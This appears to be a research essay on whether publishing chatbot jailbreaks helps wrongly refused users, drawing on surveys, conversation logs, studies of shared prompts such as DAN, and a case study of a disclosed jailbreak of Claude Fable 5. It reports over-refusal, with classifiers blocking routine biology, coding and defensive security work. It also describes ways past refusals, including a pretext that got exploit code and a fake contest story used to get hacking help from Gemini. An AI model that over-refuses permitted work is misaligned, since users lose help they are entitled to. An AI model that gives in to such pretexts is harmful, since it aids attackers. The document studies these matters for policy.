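Grosse and Ebert's data are now more than two years old. In late 2025, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, collected 388 responses to a survey posted mainly in Reddit communities about AI and productivity. They didn't ask about jailbreaking, but they asked for the most frustrating limitation of chatbots. Of 170 answers, 26 (15.3%) fell into a category the researchers called censorship, which covers over-refusal and blocked creative work. Only made-up facts drew more complaints, with 38. The researchers sorted the answers without an independent check and advise treating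 the counts as rough. The respondents were also volunteers from technology forums, where people are likely to have strong opinions about filters.

The argument for publication assumes that a refused customer has nowhere else to go, which looks doubtful, at least for enthusiasts. Among 170 active users, 82.4% used two or more chatbots. The 26 people who rated Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave its content policy as their most important reason for choosing it. In the British survey, some of the 107 people who met a refusal and never tried to get past it may have asked another chatbot instead.

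In August 2025, Tang, Qian and colleagues surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support, along with 21 mental health professionals, for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026). Thirteen of the 32 users had been refused while looking for support. Their experience is close to that of wrongly refused users, because seeking help with distress is a clearly legitimate purpose.

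But the participants had mixed views of refusals. They read accounts of refusals, mostly bad experiences taken from news reports and Reddit, and rated the effect of each on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, where 4 is the midpoint. The two groups combined rated the long-term effects higher (4.07) than the short-term ones (3.49). The samples are tiny, but they suggest a problem for the consumer argument. In mental health, the legitimate user and the person the safeguard protects can be the same. A refusal may be clumsy and hurtful and still serve a purpose, and a person in crisis who gets past it isn't obviously better off.

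### How people react to being refused

Complaints may be a poor guide to which refused users deserve a remedy. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment suggesting that wrongly refused users are no angrier than rightly refused ones. Its 480 participants, all in the United States, each tried four simulated chatbots, one for each of four safety concerns: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, participants read two neutral-sounding requests and were told to imagine a harmless purpose for one and a harmful purpose for the other. The purpose of a request for classic jokes, for example, could be to compile a light-hearted book or to find jokes to use against a group of people. Participants then saw a pre-generated answer to each request and rated it on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness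 and frustration. The experiment produced 3,840 pairs of request and answer.

The answers were of five types:

- a flat refusal;
- a refusal with an explanation;
- a refusal that pointed to a safer topic;
- a partial answer, with general information but no usable specifics and no open statement of refusal;
- a full answer.

Participants preferred full answers, whether their assigned motive was harmless or harmful. Partial answers came second, and lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals, which did worst. The assigned motive alone explained almost none of the variation in ratings. The researchers reported that the best predictor was whether the answer matched what the participant expected.

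The effect of motive depended on the type of answer, and participants with a harmful purpose reacted more negatively to refusals than those with a harmless one. On this evidence, one can infer little from a complaint about whether the person deserved an answer, and the angry users on a forum could be any mix of wrongly refused nurses and rightly refused fraudsters.

This experiment has limits. The participants were playing a part, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't verify that they stayed in it. They lost nothing when a chatbot refused, unlike a nurse who needs to know a dose or a thief who needs working malware. Each exchange also ended after one answer, so the experiment doesn't show who would have tried again.

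People disliked partial answers less than outright refusals, but the partial answers were deliberately vague. A user who needed a specific fact would still lack it, and might not realise the chatbot was holding something back. Partial answers could therefore reduce the number of people who look for a jailbreak without reducing the number who need one. Nine language models the researchers tested gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models, the systems that score answers during training, often ranked them last among the kinds of refusal.

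A later experiment gives another reason not to equate satisfaction with benefit. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants each rated 18 chatbot responses. Some were correct, some were false, and in most test conditions some were refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were rare.

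These refusals came from a chatbot that claimed not to know the answer, so the result may not carry over to safety refusals. If it does, people will tend to be pleased with whatever a jailbreak gives them, even a wrong answer like the basketball prediction Riedl got out of ChatGPT. Counting satisfied jailbreakers would then overstate how much publication helps them.

### What self-report cannot show

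None of these researchers could check whether the information people wanted was harmless. Grosse and Ebert's survey was anonymous, which makes it easier to admit to something embarrassing. But anonymity doesn't help when people misjudge themselves, and most people think their own reasons are good. Someone who wanted to read a former partner's messages might honestly describe that as seeking information, and might even feel wrongly refused. To judge a refusal, a researcher would need to know the request and something about what the person did with the answer, which a tick-box questionnaire doesn't record.

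People who plan serious crimes are probably also missing from such samples, or take part without disclosing their plans. This has little effect on counts of ordinary users, but it matters a great deal when weighing the benefits of publishing jailbreaks against the harms.

The other gap is that Grosse and Ebert asked whether people had tried to get past a refusal, but not how, whether it worked, or where the idea came from. Many of the 231 may have only repeated the question or explained themselves, and neither depends on anyone publishing anything. In Jordan's tests, repetition alone worked for a minority of refused prompts. Those who did use a special prompt may have written it themselves.

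Each unknown shrinks the group that publication could have helped. As an illustration, if 90 of the 120 information seekers wanted something harmless and one in five of those copied a published prompt, the group would be 18 people, or 2% of the 906. If half of the 90 copied one, it would be 45 people, or 5%. The survey is compatible with either figure, and with much lower ones. One more question about where the wording came from would have narrowed the range considerably.

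## What is known from jailbreaks shared in public

Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't ask whether people who got past a refusal had copied someone else's method. Forum posts and logs of real conversations partly answer that question, which helps test the third proposition, that published jailbreaks reach wrongly refused users and help them. In 2023, shared jailbreaks reached only a small fraction of ordinary users. Where the logs suggest what those people wanted, it was mostly sexual writing. By the end of that year, most of the widely shared jailbreaks that researchers tested had almost stopped working on ChatGPT's standard model.

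### Who shared jailbreaks, and where

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest history of the early period. It covers 15,140 prompts of all kinds posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places: Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks.

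Shen and colleagues traced the jailbreaks to 803 accounts, of which 632 (78.7%) had shared only one. They conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing and that nobody could guarantee how well the prompts worked. Comments under the posts often discussed whether they did. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. The most active account posted 36 over 250 days.

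Many of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts were variants of one another. Shen and colleagues sorted them by similarity of wording into 131 groups of prompts, which they call communities. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger groups came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days.

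Jailbreaks became easier to find during the year. Until August 2023, most newly shared jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord, but from September more than 75% appeared on websites, which a wrongly refused customer can search far more easily than a private chat server. However, new methods usually reached websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit. One group of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to websites, and Shen and colleagues found that Discord users had asked others not to repost them in public, to avoid detection. Enthusiasts therefore had the methods first, and people who went looking only after a refusal tended to get them late.

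### How many people copied them

The creators of WildChat, one of the two collections of conversations that Kireyev used to study refusals, gave people free access to ChatGPT without an account if they agreed that their conversations could be published. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) found that many jailbreaks in the first million conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, were exact copies of prompts circulating online.

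Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts, which appeared 9,845 times. DAN had the most users, 531 of about 205,000, counted by internet address. Together the seven reached at most about 1,300 people, or 0.6% of users, since some people may have used more than one. Less common prompts would add to that, but the researchers didn't count them.

A second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, gives a similar picture. Its conversations come mainly from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched its 777,453 English conversations, all from April to August 2023, for typical jailbreak wording. They found it in 0.43% of user messages, or 0.35% after correcting for false matches. The 6,403 matching messages contained only 2,199 different texts, so about two-thirds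 were repeats. Some repeats may come from one person pasting the same text several times, but the pattern is consistent with people copying jailbreaks more often than writing new ones.

Jailbreak messages were concentrated at the start of conversations, while insults and threats became more common as conversations went on. Many people therefore pasted a jailbreak before the chatbot had refused them anything in that conversation. Some may have been refused in an earlier conversation. Others probably wanted to see whether the jailbreak worked, which would be unsurprising on a site built for testing models. Kireyev found jailbreak-style tactics more often after a refusal than after an answer, but that comparison covers only later messages, so it is compatible with jailbreaks being concentrated at the start.

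### What people asked for

Zhao and colleagues' counts are the nearest thing to a record of what people do with shared jailbreaks. Three of the seven prompts have names that indicate erotic content, and those three account for 6,470 of the 9,845 uses, about two-thirds. On average, each of their users used the prompt about 11 times, compared with about four times for DAN.

Zhao and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if an automatic filter flagged the chatbot's answer as toxic. By that measure, the three erotic prompts succeeded 62% to 68% of the time and DAN only 16%. DAN was older and better known, so OpenAI had more reason to block it. But if a nurse used DAN to get a harmless answer about a dose, that would also count as a failure, because the filter would find nothing to flag. DAN's failures could therefore include some of the users the consumer argument depends on, but the counts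 don't show how many.

Studies of all users, with or without a jailbreak, confirm that most of what filters catch is sexual content. In WildChat, it made up 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used a language model to sort 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, and classed 34% as requests for fiction and 10% as sexually explicit. About nine in ten of the explicit conversations were also fiction.

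Among the users who asked for fiction, 2% accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%, so a count of conversations reflects a few heavy users much more than the average user. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) uses a narrower definition and the larger WildChat release of 4.7 million conversations. It finds that 10.8% of the classified prompts ask for a story, which is also below 34%, and that the typical person who asked for any made two such requests. Many of the requests were erotic, even in the part of the collection labelled non-toxic.

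Forum posts add some variety but few numbers:

- **Sexual roleplay.** Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *RICoTA*, built 609 test prompts from conversations that users of a Korean forum had posted themselves, in which they tested a social chatbot's limits or tried to start sexual talk with it. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, some users share screenshots of explicit conversations that its filter should presumably have stopped.
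- **Violence in stories.** In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), 5.6% of the Character.AI forum posts studied describe acting out combative or abusive scenes in order to feel powerful. These users had not necessarily jailbroken anything.
- **Hatred.** Zeng and colleagues checked 223 messages that the moderation tool had flagged for harassment or hate but their own word list had missed. Only 18 were aimed at the chatbot. The rest mostly asked it to produce toxic material, such as racist jokes.

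None of these studies reports what share of jailbreak use involves medical, legal or hacking questions, and none counts requests aimed at a real, named person. The moderation tool has categories for sexual content, violence, self-harm, harassment and hate, so it would not flag a question about drug interactions or a firewall. The counts leave out the user usually cited in the consumer argument, a patient or professional with an urgent factual question. Such users may be rare among jailbreakers, or nobody may have looked for them.

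The evidence partly supports the argument for publication. An adult who wants an erotic story about invented adults is usually a legitimate user. But such refusals often come from a deliberate product rule rather than a filter's mistake, and the loss is small compared with being refused a medical answer. The label "sexual" also covers material about children or a real former partner, which is harmful.

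### Whether users need publication

Publishing jailbreaks adds less if people can get past refusals on their own. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 participants to write their own jailbreaks and found that they often succeeded regardless of expertise.

A much larger study offers some support for the same conclusion. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats in 2.2 million logged conversations and found that the attempts were hardly more complex on measures such as vocabulary and readability. It counted a conversation as an attempt if an automatic filter scored the user's side as toxic, which was true of about 5% of them. These include conversations in which people simply asked for something crude, so the result is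 weak evidence of how hard it is to get past a refusal.

Many refused users probably never want a jailbreak. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates' conversations, some students reworded a refused request and others gave up. One who wanted help with an interview question lost only two turns. The chatbot refused these requests because it couldn't do what was asked, such as look at a picture, so users may react differently when a safeguard causes the refusal. Other people move to a different product. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, users who complained about filters commonly asked for or recommended other platforms, mostly because those allowed more erotic content.

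Jailbreaking may also be harder now than Yu and colleagues found, since they tested older chatbots, which relied largely on the model's own refusals. A 2026 model with a separate safety classifier is probably harder to jailbreak unaided, so a published method would matter more to users, whatever their purpose. Creo and colleagues warn that if researchers publish attacks more sophisticated than those ordinary people devise, many people could copy them and cause widespread harm before developers adapt.

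### How long a shared method stays useful

Shen and colleagues tested 55 of the shared prompts, five from each of the 11 largest groups, on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT at the time. They used 390 questions that GPT-4 had written on topics OpenAI's policy restricted, and counted a success when the model answered the question. They also asked the questions without a jailbreak.

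| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | No jailbreak | Average shared prompt | Best shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked as well in June as in March, but most had failed by November, when asking a question directly succeeded four times as often as asking it through the average shared prompt. The new version refused even a simple sum attached to one of the failed prompts, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. If so, a wrongly refused user who pasted in an old jailbreak would have been refused because of the jailbreak, however harmless the question. Three prompts from smaller groups still succeeded more than 80% of the time, but an ordinary user had no easy way to know which they were.

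Zhao and colleagues found an earlier drop in WildChat's logs, where flagged chatbot answers fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in late June 2023. Creo and colleagues found that users' own messages stayed about as toxic as before, so people were still asking for such content but getting less of it. This is hard to reconcile with the June row of the table, in which jailbreaks still worked. One explanation is that the update mainly affected sexual writing, which made up most of the flagged traffic, whereas Shen and colleagues' questions covered 13 topics.

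Developers can also catch shared methods without retraining the chatbot. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built a detector and tested it on jailbreaks that circulated between February and December 2023. When trained only on the first month of data, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A version that retrained itself every week, with no new human labels, missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The researchers tested only general-purpose jailbreaks written by people and assumed that nobody was adapting them to evade the detector, so a real developer would do worse. Jailbreak Chat, the site Albert had opened, is no longer maintained, but developers still respond to jailbreaks with fixes, as Anthropic did after Amazon reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5.

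All this reduces the benefit to refused users, because a method helps them only from the day they find it until the day it stops working. Suppose a developer blocks a jailbreak 120 days after it appears. Someone who finds it on a website after the average delay of 23 days can use it for 97 days. If it spreads as slowly as the Discord group's did, that person has only 11 days. Publication also shortens the period, since the developer can read the same websites. This is presumably why some Discord users wanted their prompts kept private.

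A jailbreak's short working life tends to limit legitimate users more than misusers. A virologist whose questions are refused every week needs a method that lasts, while a person who wants one set of dangerous instructions needs the method to work only once and can still use the instructions after the jailbreak is blocked. But some legitimate users also need only one answer, and some criminals, such as those who write scam messages, need continuing access.

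### What the logs and posts leave out

Logs record what users wrote but not why. Creo and colleagues say they sorted conversations by content because intent is difficult to measure reliably. Gupta and colleagues don't know who their users were or why they wanted the stories.

The people in these collections are also unusual, as Kireyev warned. Gupta and colleagues suggest that free access without an account may have attracted people who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content. The prospect of publication probably kept away people with private medical questions, and anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to stay away too.

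Public posts have a similar gap, because Shen and colleagues could collect only what people posted in the places they searched. Their study misses methods that people share privately or not at all, and a skilled attacker would have the strongest reason to keep a working method secret. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities about AI companions, may have the same problem. It found that fewer than 8% of the posts about relationships with a chatbot are mainly about sexual roleplay, but users may keep that subject out of public forums.

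Developers have better evidence, since they could count how many users paste in a known jailbreak and see what those users ask for. Companies publish some figures on how people use their chatbots, but Gupta and colleagues point out that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention erotic content.

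## What one disclosed jailbreak did to users of Claude Fable 5

The Claude Fable 5 case shows how a developer responded to a jailbreak and how that response affected customers who never used one, which collections of shared prompts don't show. Anthropic released the model in June 2026, withdrew it three days later after Amazon reported a jailbreak, and brought it back in July with a stricter filter. The disclosure didn't help wrongly refused users, and it left programmers with more false refusals than before, although Anthropic began loosening the filters again in September.

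### A launch with a wide margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Fable was available to everyone, while only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic says the underlying model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable's safeguards had to hold back that ability. In the month before launch the company doubled the number of people working on the safeguards, and it set the safety margin much wider than on any earlier model.

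When a classifier blocked a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

Outside testers were blocked far more often on some subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collects their results, which all come from the launch version.

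| Tester | What it measured | Refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions, on average | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in an index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable results | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and the tests are harder and more technical than everyday use. For biologists and security specialists, though, the block was nearly total. Vals AI scored the model twice, once letting Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused and once counting each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on its overall index of economically useful work only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond from 93.18% to 55.56%. Those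 nearly 38 points are questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, so the classifiers must have stopped more than a third of the test.

On GPQA, the fallback made up for many of the refusals, since the weaker model answered most of those questions correctly. The loss was larger on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, compared with a pass rate of 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may have been harder. Customers using Anthropic's API got no answer to refused requests unless they had turned on the fallback.

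Fable 5's filters caused false refusals in cybersecurity from the start, before anyone disclosed a jailbreak. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics, according to a repost on longform.social. Anthropic later listed incident response as an activity its classifiers are not meant to block.

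### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised security concerns about the new models with senior officials that week, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (carried in The Straits Times as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). It is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative, but one source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

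Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarises conflicting accounts of the next day. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had tried for nearly 24 hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to withdraw it and had heard nothing beforehand about a threat to national security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote afterwards that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that officials had acted reluctantly (insider.gr's *Amazon*, a Greek version of a Reuters story).

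On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which are legal limits on foreigners' access to a technology. The order barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Jimmy Goodrich, a policy researcher at the University of California who favours export controls on advanced AI, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" and stopped Anthropic's British and Canadian staff from doing research.

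The public learned the gist of the method only after the suspension, when an outside expert who had read Amazon's report described it. Fable 5 was already offline by then, so customers it had refused could not use the published description to get around its refusals. Some programmers may have found the same method by accident between 9 and 12 June without knowing that it counted as a jailbreak. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China of having used the method, but the basis for that suspicion is unclear. Anthropic disputed the suggestion, saying that officials had never raised it with the company.

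Amazon disclosed the jailbreak to officials, so the case is a poor test of how publication helps people who copy a method. It is better evidence of how disclosure can harm everyone else.

### Whether the jailbreak was dangerous

According to Anthropic, the technique led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, once, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. When the company tried the same tasks on weaker models, several of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested reproduced the demonstration, and the eight it names include the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

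On those results, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability, since they could have got the same output from products already on the market. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor. In its view, the technique affected only the safety margin, where it unblocked routine defensive work.

Anthropic had a stake in this judgment because its best public model was off the market. Its comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Some of these were already public, so descriptions of them may have been in weaker models' training data. The comparison doesn't show whether the same technique could have led Fable 5 to find harder vulnerabilities that no other model could find.

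Katie Moussouris provided the closest thing to an independent check. She founded the security firm Luta Security, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her and showed her the report privately. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she seems to be the only outside expert to have read it.

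By her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security but agreed to do ordinary defensive work on it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, working by hand in several steps. She regards this as the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, and denies that it was a bypass.

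Moussouris's "scripts that test the patches" may well be the same thing as Anthropic's "code demonstrating how the relevant vulnerability could be exploited", though her description sounds more innocent. To test whether a patch works, a programmer often has to try to exploit the vulnerability, and an attacker could use the resulting script against any system that hasn't been patched. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris found the jailbreak easy to carry out but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

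Dozens of other specialists took her side and signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", CyberScoop reported, although Moussouris acknowledges that the colleagues who joined her hadn't read Amazon's report. The trade site Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, but admitted that it knew little about the specifics. It also pointed out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in writing the rules by which the industry judges jailbreaks. The support for her view rested largely on Anthropic's account and one expert's reading.

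The other parties said little in public about how dangerous they thought the technique was:

- **Amazon** told Fortune that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.
- **The Commerce Department's** export-control bureau didn't immediately answer Reuters. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 1 July that his officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a statement that Miami Herald quotes.
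- **The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, the department's AI testing body, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, that supports Anthropic's view that Amazon hadn't found a serious hole, but the public learned of that rating from Anthropic. The controls are weak evidence of danger. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive for them, citing the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Based on what is public, "minor" seems a fair description of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it is less certain that it describes everything their method could have obtained.

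### The fix and who paid for it

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Its users had been without it for 19 days, about six times as long as they had been able to use it before that.

The model returned with a new classifier, trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The company also acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) relies on Anthropic's word for these claims.

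A follow-up post by Anthropic makes the oddity of this plain. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers aim to block entirely.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits. The classifiers block this too, until Anthropic has better ways to tell who is asking.
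- **Low-risk dual use**, which includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as its safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and fixing known flaws, which it doesn't mean to block.

By Anthropic's own description, most of what Amazon's researchers obtained belongs in the low-risk category. The company had therefore trained a filter to stop work it would mostly prefer to allow, and the filter was also catching benign work.

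A filter can learn to recognise a long, peculiar jailbreak like DAN without blocking many other users, as Piet and colleagues' detector did. But the method in Amazon's report looked like an ordinary request from a programmer, so a filter that recognises it will tend to block programmers too.

Moussouris had predicted this in June, arguing that nobody could remove the capability without making the model worse at repairing software. After the model returned, she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that her prediction had come true, because Fable 5 now handed coding and debugging tasks to Opus 4.8 whenever they tripped the new filter. Her evidence is thin. She relies mainly on Anthropic's own admission, and her most striking example, a question about bee flatulence that set off a filter, concerns biological weapons, not code. The direction of the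 change is well established, but its size is unknown. Neither she nor Anthropic gives false-refusal rates from before and after the change, and the launch-time tests can't provide them because the testers finished before the new classifier existed.

Many users probably lost little, because Opus 4.8 still answered their requests. The people who stood to lose most were doing difficult defensive work at organisations too small or obscure to qualify for Mythos.

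How much of this to blame on disclosure depends on what would have happened without the government's order. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, and the severity scale it later proposed gives its lowest rating to techniques that add no capability. Without the order, the company might have fixed the flaw more slowly and with less damage to ordinary coding, or left it alone. Much of the harm to users therefore came from the reaction to the report. But a private report can also lead a developer to add a filter, and a published jailbreak puts at least as much pressure on it to act. The case for publication as a repair has to account for these new filters, which affect customers who never used the jailbreak.

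The harm may have spread to other companies' customers. Moussouris thought that every US developer was under pressure to adopt oversensitive filters, and Techzine suggested that the affair had led OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models in stages. Neither offers direct evidence of OpenAI's reasons.

### Why biology refusals fell in August

On 7 August, five weeks after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced an update to reduce refusals in a different subject, biology. In the company's own testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

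Three explanations are available. The update could have been planned tuning, a response to complaints, or an effect of the jailbreak affair.

Planned tuning is the best-supported explanation for the update. The near-total biology block at launch was deliberate, and a more precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer. Anthropic told Axios in June, well before the update, that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). The work Anthropic describes also appears to have taken several weeks. Staff rewrote the classifier's rules for what to allow, describing harmless uses in detail. They consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

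Complaints probably helped bring about the looser safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the over-blocking as a running joke and reports that some users' sessions had stopped partway through a task. One observer joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Customers could also leave. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to AI models, told Axios in September that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Such pressure could have determined how soon Anthropic loosened the safeguards, even if the company had always meant to.

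There is little evidence that disclosure played a part in the biology update. Amazon's report concerned cybersecurity, and Anthropic's explanation of the update doesn't mention it. If anything, the summer's events count against the idea that exposing a jailbreak pushes a developer to relax its filters. Cybersecurity, where the jailbreak was disclosed, got a stricter filter, while biology, which drew the loudest jokes, got a looser one. But this compares only two subjects at one company, and the original biology block was so broad that it could hardly have become stricter.

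The 85% covers all biology fallbacks, not just mistaken ones. Anthropic gives no figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses.

### The cyber margin from September to November

Cybersecurity users waited longer, until Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. Axios more cautiously reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. Part of the drop came from a policy change rather than greater accuracy, because Anthropic now let people use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them.

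In June, the jailbreak consisted of getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Less than three months later, Anthropic allowed this as an ordinary use of the successor model. This fits the company's claim that the behaviour was never very dangerous, and suggests that many of the users the July classifier blocked were legitimate. Anthropic still prohibited writing exploit code, which the technique had gotten Fable 5 to do once.

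The new version still made mistakes. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes how the system treated a simple request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk and diverted it to Opus 4.8, even though Fable had set up the cloud account.

Anthropic loosened the filters again on 9 November, when it announced Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Early testing in the company's apps found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. It still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research for people outside its verification programmes.

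These are again the company's own measurements. Le Goff notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that users can't learn from them how likely the model is to block their own requests. He also mentions an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 handed over to Opus 4.8 when asked for a plan to make an application more secure, which is plainly defensive work.

If the September and November figures measured the same thing, two successive cuts of 60% would leave about 16% of the cybersecurity blocks that users met in July and August. November's users would be worse off than users at launch only if the July classifier had multiplied such blocks more than sixfold. Anthropic said the classifier flagged harmless requests "more often", which doesn't suggest so large an increase, so by November the filter was probably less intrusive than at launch. In that case, the extra false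 refusals that followed Amazon's report lasted between two and four months.

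## What misusers gain from jailbreaks

The fourth proposition is that misusers gain less from a published jailbreak than wrongly refused users do. Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 seems to have given attackers almost nothing new, since weaker models could do the same work, but that was one technique in one subject. The proposition holds best for fairly skilled people doing routine criminal work, because they have plenty of other tools. It is weakest for unskilled people who want to hurt someone they know and for people who need an ability that only the newest models have.

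### How known abusers got past refusals

AI developers publish threat reports on abuse they found and stopped. If published jailbreaks were important to serious misusers, some should appear in these reports. The most detailed recent one, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic doesn't name a published jailbreak in any of them.

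Some abusers make up their own cover story. Google describes someone who asked Gemini, its chatbot, to find weaknesses in a compromised system. Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The person then claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag exercise, a legal hacking contest, and got useful help. They used the same story for several weeks while working on phishing and other attacks. Google reports that other abusers posed as students or researchers. These stories are hard to screen out because real students and contestants ask the same questions.

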